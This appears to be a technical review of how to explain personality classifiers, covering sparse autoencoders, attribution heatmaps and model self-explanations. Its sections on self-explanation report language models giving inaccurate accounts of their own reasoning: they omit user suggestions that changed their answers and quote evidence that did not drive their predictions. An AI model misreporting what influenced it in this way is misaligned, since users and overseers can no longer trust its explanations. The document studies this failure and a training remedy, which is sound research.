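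Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent half an hour exploring the news classifier with SAEfarer. They liked the rankings and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, but they found the extracts too short. Some articles looked so ambiguous that the classifier's apparent mistake might have been a labeling error, and the students needed the full text to tell. Pasting an extract into the tool's test box could also change the activations, because the original ones had depended on words outside the extract. Most of the students wanted to start from a text and see every latent active in it, as someone explaining a single personality prediction would need to do. The trial didn't measure whether the students' conclusions about the classifier were correct.

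The same steps would work on a BERT classifier for introversion and extraversion. A researcher could cut the Kaggle users' posts into about 43,000 fragments of 256 words, run the classifier on each one, train an autoencoder on one layer's activations at every token, and make a confusion matrix for each latent. The latents and percentages below are invented to illustrate this.

| Tokens with the highest activations | Fragments | Predicted introvert | Extraverts wrongly predicted introvert |
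|---|---|---|---|
| (All fragments, for comparison) | 43,000 | 80% | 10% |
| "INTJ", "INFP", "ISTP" | 6,000 | 97% | 2% |
| "alone", "by myself" | 3,500 | 90% | 8% |
| Names of computer games | 1,200 | 93% | 24% |

The comparison row is needed because the dataset is so unbalanced that a latent whose fragments are 80% "introvert" has no visible relation to the prediction. The latent for type names would reveal the leaked labels, and it would group several type codes that a word-by-word heatmap would show separately. The researcher would investigate the latent for games as a source of mistakes, since the classifier seems to label extraverts who write about games as introverts. The researcher would then read that latent's heatmaps to check that it really concerns games.

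The heatmaps require an autoencoder trained on every token. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) trains its autoencoder on a single position per text, which for BERT is the opening [CLS] marker. This takes only 10,000 to 100,000 texts, so the Kaggle fragments would be enough. But the method identifies patterns in the text as a whole, so it gives no values for individual tokens that a heatmap could colour.

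### Activation and contribution

The rankings in SAEfarer are correlational, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. In the illustration, the games latent might influence the classifier, or it might just be active in posts that contain something else the classifier uses. A heatmap of activations can't distinguish between these possibilities either.

A gradient gives a first estimate of a latent's influence. Let g be the slopes of the logit z with respect to the activations h at a token. Removing latent i from that token subtracts f_i·u_i from h. If the slopes stay constant, the logit falls by

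contribution = f_i × (g·u_i)

The part in brackets is the effect on the logit per unit of activation, and it can be negative. For example, two latents might be active on the word "party" in "I dread a party". One stands for leisure and has an activation of 4 and an effect of 0.05 per unit on the Introversion logit, so it contributes 0.2. The other stands for reluctance and has an activation of 1 and an effect of 0.9 per unit, so it contributes 0.9. An activation map would shade "party" four times as deeply for leisure as for reluctance, although reluctance contributes more than four times as much to the prediction.

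To check the estimate, the program ablates the latent by setting f_i to zero, then reruns the remaining layers and records how far the logit falls. Liu and Deng point out that this is the same as subtracting f_i·u_i from the original activations and changing nothing else, so any change in the output must come from that latent. They tested pairs of latents active at the same position, only one of which promoted a coherent group of output tokens. Ablating that latent changed the relevant logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Ablating the comparison latents, which they had matched for size, changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13.

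In the toy predictor, ablation can succeed where removing words one at a time failed, depending on the layer. The formula was z = 2·min(1, a + b) − c, where a, b and c stand for "INTJ", "alone" and "party". An early layer might have one latent for "INTJ" and another for "alone". Ablating either would leave the logit at 1, because the other is enough. A later layer might have a single latent for signs of introversion, with an activation of min(1, a + b). Ablating it would lower the logit from 1 to −1, the full 2 points that the two words supply together. However, this latent might be active at the opening marker instead of at either word. The heatmap would then show that the predictor had detected introversion, but not where in the post it found the evidence.

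An average over all texts can understate the influence of a latent that is rarely active. Suppose a latent for type names shifts the predicted probability by 0.4 whenever it is active, but is active in only 2% of fragments. Its average effect over all fragments is 0.008, which looks negligible. Le Bail and colleagues therefore report two averages, one over all texts and one over the texts that activate the latent.

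Dugan and colleagues rank latents by effect on a task that resembles personality prediction, because their classifier also infers something about an author from style. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, to distinguish AI-written peer reviews from human ones. They then adapted autoencoders to four of its layers and trained a logistic regression on each latent's highest activation in the review. In a logistic regression, the contribution is exactly the activation times a weight, so no approximation is necessary. These are some of the most influential latents:

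| Label | Average effect on the "AI" logit | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | +0.99 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Double colons after bold headings | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |

A personality classifier might use stylistic cues like the human reviewers' "I" and "seems". The double colons are more like a type name on a personality forum, an accident of the data that nearly reveals the answer.

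They also tested the labels and the effects together. For each latent, they had a language model rewrite the reviews to remove only what the label described, then compared the resulting change in the logit with the latent's calculated contribution. The rank correlations were between 0.69 and 0.81 for peer reviews, but only between 0.36 and 0.62 for a broader mix of texts. The same test would suit personality classifiers. Rewriting a user's posts without "seems" leaves ordinary sentences, whereas removal methods are hard to trust because they leave gaps in the text.

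### The author's personality and the model's persona

Most research in 2025 and 2026 on personality inside language models is about the character the model plays. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to be bubbly, and a user writes to it that they hate parties. The user seems introverted, the chatbot's persona is extraverted, and the model may represent both. A heatmap meant to explain a prediction about the user must use the model's representation of the user.

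Persona studies usually put the model in character and compare its activations. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano. They then gave the model the characters' self-descriptions, asked it unrelated questions, and used its activations to fit a direction for each trait. The directions cleanly separated adjectives for opposite ends of a trait. Adding them to the activations reliably changed which statements the model chose to describe itself but had little effect on open-ended writing, so a direction can evidently detect a trait well without giving much control over behaviour.

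*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) computes persona directions for 16 traits by subtracting averages, then uses the activations at the end of a chatbot's instructions to predict how it will behave. Going by these predictions, the chatbots' designers misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) looks for autoencoder latents that differ between prompts for high and low levels of a trait, and adjusts them to change the personality of the model's writing. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) similarly contrasts high-trait and low-trait replies to the same situations, then intervenes on the representations it finds.

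Persona directions might still work on an author's posts, because a model trained to predict text benefits from keeping track of who is writing. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) offers some encouragement, finding that the relations among trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct closely match the relations among traits in people's ratings of fictional characters. But Frising and Balcells used self-descriptions that express the traits openly, which a forum user's posts often don't. Anyone using such a direction for a heatmap should first check that it predicts real writers' types.

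The best layer may differ too. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three open models statements typical of 14 personas, five of them based on the Big Five, and found large differences in the activations only in the final third of the layers. The probes that Deas and McKeown trained on impressions of authors did best at or before the middle of the model. The two studies used different texts and measures, so their results may not reflect a real difference between authors and personas, but the discrepancy is a good reason to try several layers.

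*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) uses both standard datasets and learns a list of 128 numbers for each person, adjusting it until a Qwen model that receives it as extra input predicts that person's posts well. The paper calls this list a latent, but it is unrelated to autoencoders, and it can't colour tokens because it describes a whole person. Cho and Cheong tested whether the lists capture personality by having the model answer everyday questions using the lists of new people, then predicting each person's type from the answers. The AUC was 0.754 for the Kaggle users but only 0.563 for the Essays students. With a random other person's list, it was 0.499 and 0.473, respectively. The lists therefore capture something related to declared MBTI types, though type names in the Kaggle posts may account for part of the result.

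### Doubtful labels and missed occurrences

Automatic labels tend to be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data, a language model will probably label the latent "Tom", and the label will pass every test on that data. In an informal check, about half of their labels were almost perfect and the others were too broad to varying degrees. On a personality forum, a latent labelled "INTJ" might respond to "I'm an INTJ" but not to "my sister is an INTJ", and the label would hide this important distinction.

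Labels also describe strong activations better than weak ones. One latent in SAEfarer activates most strongly on mentions of nuclear weapons and more weakly on "troops" and "threat". Another responds to the Space Shuttle and, more weakly, to someone being "shuttled" around. The faintly highlighted tokens in a heatmap may therefore have little to do with its label.

A white token doesn't prove that the pattern is absent, because a latent can fail to activate on text that contains its pattern. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, and counted how many of them activated it. Among 1,347 latents that had scored well on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain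 these failures, since human judges found 79% of the texts that failed indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples. In autoencoders with more latents, each latent activated on a smaller share of the new texts on average. One known cause is that a specific latent can activate in place of a general one, such as a latent for algebra in place of one for mathematics. A latent for personality types might likewise miss "INTJ" if that code had its own latent.

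### Reconstruction error and simpler methods

An autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, and the part it loses may matter to the prediction. Le Bail and colleagues test this by replacing the activations with their reconstruction and counting how often the classifier's prediction stays the same. This measure can mislead on unbalanced data. If a classifier predicts "N" for 89% of the Kaggle fragments, a reconstruction so poor that the classifier always predicted "N" would still preserve 89% of its predictions. Comparing the logits before and after the replacement would be a stricter test.

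Simple methods often match or beat autoencoders, as in two large comparisons from 2025 that Peng and colleagues summarise. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as detecting happy tweets, and found that classifiers trained on latents did no better than those trained directly on the activations. Wu and colleagues tested how well methods detect 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the autoencoder, including logistic regression and asking a language model. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. They argue that autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, and less useful for detecting known ones. By this reasoning, a probe is better for colouring a post by introversion, while an autoencoder might find something like the computer games in the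 illustration.

Dugan and colleagues report a more favourable result. A classifier using latents from the original Gemma model had an F1 score of 92.2 on new kinds of text, compared with 75.2 for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model did better on text like its training data. But the classifier's higher score on new text may come from the original model's activations rather than the latents, since the main comparison doesn't include a logistic regression trained directly on those activations.

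## Asking the language model which words it relied on

Probes and sparse autoencoders need a model's activations, which a user can't get when a company offers the model only through an API. But the user can still ask the model which words led to its answer. This takes one extra request and gives a reply in ordinary language. For the toy post ("INTJ here, happiest alone, though I went to one party"), a model might reply that the writer names an introverted type and prefers to be alone. It might add that either fact would have been enough, which a single score per word can't express. However, it is hard to know whether the reply correctly describes what led to the answer.

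### From quotes to colours

*SEER* (2025), a benchmark for finding signs of emotion in text, tests two ways for a model to mark its evidence. The model either returns only the relevant passages or repeats the whole text with asterisks around them. Repeating the text shows exactly where each passage is, if the model copies accurately. For a Kaggle user's 50 posts, it is more practical to ask for short quotes with post numbers and have a program find and colour the quotes.

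To get different shades, the user can ask the model to rate each phrase, for example from −3 (strong evidence against introversion) to +3 (strong evidence for it). The program then gives each token its phrase's rating. In the toy post, a model might rate "INTJ" +3, "happiest alone" +2 and "party" −1. These ratings look like attribution scores, but they have no unit and needn't add up to the logit. "Happiest" gets the same colour as "alone", although the toy predictor ignores "happiest". White only means that the model didn't mention the word.

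Language models don't always quote exactly. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to base its explanations of Big Five predictions on direct quotes. One explanation mentions "playing sports", but the student had written "play sports". A program that searches for the exact words would leave "play sports" unhighlighted in the heatmap, so the program should report how many quotes it couldn't find.

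### Personality systems that give evidence

*Prompting-in-a-Series* (Tan, Kwan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PICEPR, a system that predicts personality on both Essays and the Kaggle data. One language model summarises the user's text, with evidence for each trait. Another picks which of 77 narrower characteristics, such as "empathy" or "procrastination", the text shows. A third reads the summary and the list, then writes evidence and a label for each trait.

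With GPT-4o in all three roles, balanced accuracy on the five Essays traits was between 0.65 and 0.71. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two classes' hit rates, so guessing scores 0.5. Prompting GPT-4o once for evidence and labels directly from the essay scored between 0.51 and 0.60. These results show that the intermediate steps helped, but they don't show that the evidence in the final output affected the labels. The last model also doesn't receive the original text, so its evidence may include words the user didn't write.

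*Cognitive Alignment in Personality Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoMBTI, which finds other people's labelled posts that are similar to the new one and has a language model predict the type by comparing them. Its accuracy on the Kaggle data averaged 85% over the four pairs of letters. The similar posts are useful to read alongside a prediction, but they don't show which of the user's own words influenced it.

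### Why the quoted words may not be the ones that mattered

The model generates its explanation one token at a time, as it generated the answer, and ordinary training doesn't check whether the words it cites affected that answer. A convincing explanation can come from common beliefs about personality, such as that introverts write about solitude and extraverts about parties.

PICEPR's training data shows how easily a model can find evidence for a conclusion it didn't reach. To prepare the data, the researchers gave a model the correct labels and asked it to extract supporting evidence from the text. A model can presumably do the same for its own answer, whatever led to it. Asking for the evidence before the label helps somewhat, because the label can then depend on the evidence, though it can still depend directly on the posts.

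The wording of the request also affects the explanation. GPT-4o-mini predicted the extraversion of 226 students from the introductions they posted to a course forum, and Harbison and Goel had one person classify its explanations. With a basic prompt, 50.0% of the explanations cited only language, such as word choice, and the rest cited topics or demographic facts. When the prompt told the model to consider only style and language, the share citing only language rose to 67.7%.

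With the basic prompt, sports and fitness came up 14 times in correct predictions of high extraversion and 14 times in incorrect ones. The model may stereotype extraverts as sporty. The explanations could still be faithful, since the model could have relied on sports and been wrong about the student.

In a masking test, Harbison and Goel replaced most content words with underscores, keeping function words, emotional vocabulary and some words about thinking. With the prompt about style, the correlation between the model's predictions and the students' questionnaire results fell from 0.226 to 0.062. The model's small success therefore seems to have depended mostly on content words, although two thirds of its explanations cited only language. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the boundary between language and topic is vague. For example, one explanation in the language category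 mentions the student's focus on "personal academic interests". Texts full of underscores are also unlike the model's usual input, which may account for some of the drop.

### The self-attribution study

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how accurately models report what influenced their answers, using 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". The model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

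To test whether a suggestion influenced the model's answer, the researchers compared that answer with four the model gave to the same question without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer and at most one of the four matched it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer, or if at least three of the four matched the suggested answer. They didn't score cases where exactly two matched.

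An omission is a failure to name an influential suggestion, and a false attribution is the naming of a non-influential one. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.50. These are the results for eleven leading models:

| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 80% | 9% | 0.56 |
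| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 1% | 0.53 |

Most of the models rarely named the suggestion even when it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini usually named it whether or not it had affected the answer.

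Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models with a method called CREDIT. They collected each model's own replies, measured the influence of the supplied information, and rewrote only the last line of each reply to match the measured influence. Then they fine-tuned the model on the corrected replies. This is counterfactual training, because the labels come from what the model answers when the information is missing. The table shows the results on 105 new questions.

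| Model | Omissions, before and after | False attributions, before and after | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100%, 14% | 1%, 14% | 0.49, 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 6% | 21%, 14% | 0.80, 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66%, 7% | 14%, 20% | 0.60, 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56%, 19% | 19%, 12% | 0.62, 0.85 |

On the full 1,708 questions, the trained models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, well above the best of the eleven leading models. Simpler remedies failed on Qwen3-8B. Training on shuffled labels left its balanced accuracy at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning gave a score of 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final line, which is the part a user reads. A stricter instruction to name only information that changed the answer raised its score by at most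 0.07.

A shortcut could explain some of the improvement. An influential suggestion always matches the answer, so a rule that names the suggestion whenever the two agree scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule is useless when every answer agrees with the suggestion, but the three main trained models still scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on such answers. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models learned to introspect. Even a classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion could predict influence fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78.

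The trained models still made mistakes. Qwen3-8B accepted a wrong suggestion that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas* and reported relying on nothing. Without the suggestion, it had answered Bobby Ewing all four times. The training also didn't always carry over to other kinds of information. When Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions, its balanced accuracy for search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

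A type name in a forum post resembles a suggestion because it points directly to an answer. If the leading models treat type names the way they treat suggestions, they will often copy the type from "I'm an INTJ" but quote a remark about quiet evenings as their evidence. Training on trivia might not prevent this.

The study's definition of influence handles redundant cues poorly. In the toy post, both "INTJ" and "alone" would count as non-influential, so a model that correctly named both would be scored as making two false attributions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, and that finding pieces that matter only jointly would require removing them together.

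### Editing the text to change the answer

Instead of asking for quotes, a user can ask the model to make the smallest edit that would change its answer, and then colour the edited words. Like removing words in groups, this can handle redundant cues such as "INTJ" and "alone".

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a film review or the relation between two sentences, edited the text to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

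When the model was asked to identify its key evidence before editing, its edits became smaller and overlapped more with evidence that people had marked, but they changed the answer less often. Asking for reasons first therefore made the explanations more plausible and less faithful. Even a successful edit is limited evidence of what the model relied on, because it can work by adding something new. For example, inserting "I'm the life of every party" might change a prediction of introversion without showing which words had caused it.

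*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares the evidence in models' explanations with the evidence used by a simple linear classifier, and finds systematic differences between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. An explanation can disagree with the linear classifier and still be faithful, because the classifier is a different model. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to name the word that a feature attribution method ranks as most influential. This could teach a model the method's mistakes. With occlusion, for example, the model would learn to name "party" for the toy post.

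### Removing the evidence and asking again

In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had five language models list the signs of each trait and tag matching passages in people's writing. They then removed those passages and asked for the prediction again. GPT-4o's average accuracy on Essays was 0.57 both before and after, which might suggest the passages made no difference.

But its answers changed a great deal. Its hit rate fell from 0.89 to 0.46 for essays high in openness and rose from 0.20 to 0.75 for essays low in openness. By a rough calculation, it rated about 85% of the essays high before the removal and 36% after. The passages clearly affected its answers without making them more accurate. Mistral, another of the five models, rated more essays high after the removal, up from about 54% to 83%. A test of self-reported evidence should therefore compare the answers before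 and after the removal, rather than their accuracy.

It also needs a control. Bhandarkar and colleagues found that models changed 20–40% of their decisions when details such as the wording of the prompt varied, so some answers may change whatever text is missing. For a prediction of introversion, a suitable procedure is:

1. Ask for a one-word answer 20 times, each in a new session, and record how often it is "introvert".
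2. In one session that gave this answer, ask for the exact passages that supported it, up to a tenth of the text. Without a limit, the model could quote nearly everything.
3. Remove those passages wherever they occur. Removing whole sentences avoids leaving unnatural gaps.
4. Ask the original question about the shortened text 20 times, again in new sessions. In the old session, the model could repeat its earlier answer or reread the quotes.
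5. Make 20 more versions of the original text, each with randomly chosen sentences of the same total length removed, and ask about each one once.

Suppose the model answers "introvert" 18 times out of 20 for the full text, 9 times when the passages it quoted as evidence are removed, and 17 times when random text is removed instead. A gap as large as 9 against 17 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the quoted passages probably mattered as a group. The test doesn't show which of them mattered most.

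If removing the quoted words doesn't change the model's answer, the model may have ignored them, or words it didn't quote may have been enough to support the same answer. On personality forums, those other words are most likely type names. The next step is to remove the type names alone, and then the type names and the quoted words together, because either may be enough on its own, as in the toy post.

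## From scores to coloured text and word lists

Most attribution methods return one number for each token. To turn these scores into a heatmap, a researcher or software determines how split words are rejoined, which tokens are left out, and how deep a colour each score gets. These choices can change what a reader concludes from the same scores.

### From tokens to words

Suppose a tokenizer splits "INTJ" into "int" and "j", which score 0.3 and 1.5 in a prediction of Judging. Adding the scores gives the word 1.8, averaging them gives 0.9, and keeping the larger gives 1.5. Adding suits integrated gradients and SHAP because their scores sum to the change in the logit, and adding preserves that total. Averaging makes a word look weaker just because the tokenizer split it, and tokenizers mostly split rare words, such as type names. Interpreto works with whole words by default because Poché and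 colleagues consider pieces of words hard to interpret.

Some researchers discard awkward pieces instead. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) studies a BERT model that reads a transcript of someone describing a picture and judges whether the speaker has dementia. It drops punctuation, special tokens and word endings of one or two letters but keeps longer pieces, so "ing" and "tin" appear in its list of the tokens that, according to SHAP, push the model most towards predicting dementia. The same filter would do more harm on posts from a personality forum. In the example above, it would delete "j", the only piece that distinguishes INTJ from INTP.

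Merging different forms of a word is riskier than merging its pieces. In the dementia study, "dry" had an average SHAP score of 0.045 over 12 uses, and "drying" had −0.016 over 20. Merging them would give an average of 0.007, so two opposite effects would look like almost no effect. When Zafar and colleagues added token SHAP scores into sentence scores, the sentence scores often varied more between runs than the token scores did. A long sentence can also get a high total just by having more tokens.

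The markers at the start and end of a text also have scores. Hiding them makes the map easier to read, but the visible scores no longer add up to the change in the logit. If the opening marker accounts for 0.8 of a total of 2, the coloured words account for only 1.2, and the caption should give the missing 0.8.

When researchers split long texts into fragments, as Saeteros and colleagues did, the model might classify three of an average user's five fragments as introverted and two as extraverted. If a program printed the five heatmaps one after another, they would look like a single explanation. But in many tools, a positive score means support for whichever class the model predicted, so red could stand for introversion in one fragment and extraversion in the next. Assigning a fixed colour to each class avoids this.

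### Signs, colour scales and thresholds

Some heatmaps drop the sign and show only the size of each score. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used integrated gradients and calculated average scores both ways. The word "cookies" (the picture shows a cookie theft) averaged 0.11 with the sign and 0.30 without it. These figures imply that nearly a third of the word's total influence counted against dementia, which a map without signs would not show.

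The colour scale matters even more. A predictor might give an empty text a logit of 0 for Introversion, post A a logit of 2 (a probability of 88%) and post B a logit of 0.2 (55%). In each post, three words account for the whole difference from the empty text.

| | "alone" | "quiet" | "party" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, scores | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Post B, scores | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Post A, divided by its own largest score | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
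| Post B, divided by its own largest score | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Post B, divided by the largest score in either post | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

If the program scales each text separately, the two heatmaps have identical colours. A reader would think the evidence for introversion was equally strong in both posts, although the model's prediction for post B is barely better than chance. If the program uses the same scale for both texts, post B is almost white.

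*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used a shared scale, dividing every SHAP value by 0.405, the largest in its data. On such a scale, one extreme score, perhaps from a leaked type name, can make every other text look blank. A program can reduce this effect by giving the deepest colour to every score above, say, the 99th percentile. Printing the predicted probability beside each map also helps, whichever scale the program uses.

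A threshold can hide how weak the evidence is, just as separate scaling can. Zafar and colleagues highlighted the top 10% of tokens, which would be about 26 words in a 256-word fragment, however little those words affected the prediction. A fixed minimum score is better here because it can leave a text with no highlights.

### Ranking words across many texts

One heatmap explains one prediction. To find out which words matter to a classifier in general, a researcher has to combine each word's scores from many texts. Saeteros and colleagues tried five ways of doing this:

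- the count, or how often the word appears with a positive (or negative) score;
- the sum of its scores;
- its maximum score;
- its mean score;
- the geometric mean of the sum and the maximum, √(sum × maximum).

The choice can reverse the order of two words. In the table below, word X scores 0.1 every time, while word Y has one high score and nine tiny ones. Word Z is very common but barely matters in any single text.

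| Word | Count | Sum | Maximum | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 0.1 in each of ten uses | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Y: 0.6 once, 0.01 nine times | 10 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.069 | 0.64 |
| Z: 0.02 in each of 1,000 uses | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

X ranks above Y by sum or mean, but below Y by maximum or geometric mean. The mean is best for finding words that usually push the prediction in one direction. The maximum is better for finding leaked labels, which may determine the prediction in only a few texts.

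Saeteros and colleagues relied mainly on the geometric mean, which they regard as a balance between consistent and peak influence. But word Z almost ties with word Y on this measure because the sum grows each time a word is used. Doubling the number of texts would raise Z's geometric mean by about 41%, even if the model treated the word the same way. This may partly explain why ordinary words such as "people" and "time" rank highly for several traits in their results.

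They also left out words with fewer than ten uses, to avoid drawing conclusions from rare ones. That rule isn't strict enough by itself, since one person can easily write the same word ten times. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also required a word to appear in at least five transcripts on average. However, they trained their model five times and added up the counts from every run on the same 48 transcripts, so "something", the third word in their list of evidence for dementia, has a count of 25 but appears only five times in the transcripts. Scores also varied between runs. The average for "cookies" was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so its sign could easily depend on the random numbers used in training.

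Saeteros and colleagues also filter out incorrect predictions. This makes sense for studying how extraverts write, but not for studying the classifier. If "party" makes the model misclassify introverts who write about parties, the filter removes those texts from the ranking, along with the evidence that the word is misleading.

### What a word cloud hides

A word cloud prints the top words in different sizes. Size normally represents frequency, but Saeteros and colleagues used it for the combined attribution score, with separate clouds for positive and negative scores. A reader can't tell from the cloud whether a large word had a moderate effect in hundreds of texts or a huge effect in one. The cloud also doesn't show how much the scores vary, or whether the same word is equally large in the cloud for the opposite class. Long words cover more of the page than short ones with the same score.

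The most serious loss in a word cloud is context. "Party" might come from "I love a party", "I dread a party" or "the Labour Party". Saeteros and colleagues recognised this problem and read the ten original texts with the highest overall scores for each class, as well as others that contained the top words. This is much better than using the cloud alone, but the highest-scoring texts are also likely to be the most stereotypical. A random sample of texts containing each word would better represent how it is used.

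A bar chart is better for showing the ranking itself. It takes up about the same space and can include the number of uses and an error bar.

### How people read coloured text

Even a well-made heatmap can mislead, because people don't judge a word by its colour alone. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews, with random colours on the words. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the maps. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word makes a bigger patch of colour.

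The effect of word length reappeared in a study with German sentences and in another that used real scores from integrated gradients. A word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German study. Words in all capitals also got higher ratings in that study than other words of the same colour, which could be a problem with posts full of codes like "INTJ". Jacovi and colleagues later found an effect of capitalisation in English too.

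Participants also compared the colours within a sentence. One counted four shades and gave a word a 3 because it had the third darkest. A shared colour scale therefore solves only part of the problem, since the darkest word on a pale map may still look important. Other participants let their own opinions influence their ratings. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Readers could dismiss punctuation for the same reason, even though a personality classifier may well use it.

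Schuff and colleagues then replaced the colours with a bar for each word. This removed the effect of word length, but people still judged the words relative to each other.

Neighbouring words also affect how people rate a word's importance. Jacovi and colleagues ran a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. When they coloured the words at random, a word's rating moved towards the importance shown for the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". If the two were unrelated, the contrast pushed the rating the other way. With real SHAP scores, the word on the right had the stronger influence within phrases, so there is no simple correction. The researchers question whether heatmaps should colour single words at all.

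One alternative is to link parts of the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes explanations that mark interactions between pairs of tokens or phrases. In the toy post, a link between "INTJ" and "alone" could show that the two words are redundant.

### Do highlights help?

An explanation that helps someone understand a model should also help them predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students and a classifier of film reviews. The students predicted the model's answers, saw explanations, and then predicted again. In one version of the test they predicted answers for new reviews, and in the other for edited versions of reviews they had seen. The model was wrong on half of the reviews, so judging the reviews correctly was not enough to predict its answers.

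LIME raised the students' accuracy on text by 0.99 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9.58, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to be useful. When the task was to predict income from a table of personal data, the gain was 11.25 points, so the method can help when the features are few and clear. The text explanations listed five words with numerical weights, and a coloured map might do better or worse.

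One example shows how a list of top words can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The five words LIME listed all had weights below 0.04, while the constant in its formula was 0.91. Changing three of those words turned the prediction negative, which one would not expect from such small weights. A heatmap with colours scaled to this one sentence would have made the five words look decisive and hidden how small their weights were.

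The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating for text, 4.78 out of 7, although its measured benefit was negligible. Across all the methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Asking users to rate a personality heatmap is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

Highlights may also make people too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), a language model marks the facts in its reasoning that come from the question. People checked answers in about 47 seconds with these highlights and 62 without them, but were more inclined to believe that a highlighted answer was right. But when Zafar and colleagues asked people to spot promotional Wikipedia articles, highlighted words made them about 37% slower on average, though the times varied widely.

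### Why almost any word seems to fit

Personality heatmaps look plausible more easily than most other heatmaps because the traits are broad. Openness, for example, covers art, ideas, imagination and curiosity. Many common words relate to at least one of these, and a reader who already knows the predicted trait only has to find the connection.

"College" ranks highly for both extraversion and openness in the results of Saeteros and colleagues, who connect it with social life in the first case and intellectual curiosity in the second. Both readings are reasonable, but students wrote all the texts, so the word could have turned up under any trait. "People" and "time" appear for both Judging and Perceiving. Saeteros and colleagues suggest that these words might refer to commitments for one type and looser social contact for the other, but they allow that the classification may just be ambiguous.

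The hypothesis was that the most influential words would fit Big Five theory, apart from a few misfits due to the classifier's imperfections. It doesn't specify how many misfits would count against it. Suppose a reader can connect three in ten ordinary words with a given trait. A list of 20 random words would then contain about six that seem to fit, which is enough to write a convincing paragraph about what the model has learned.

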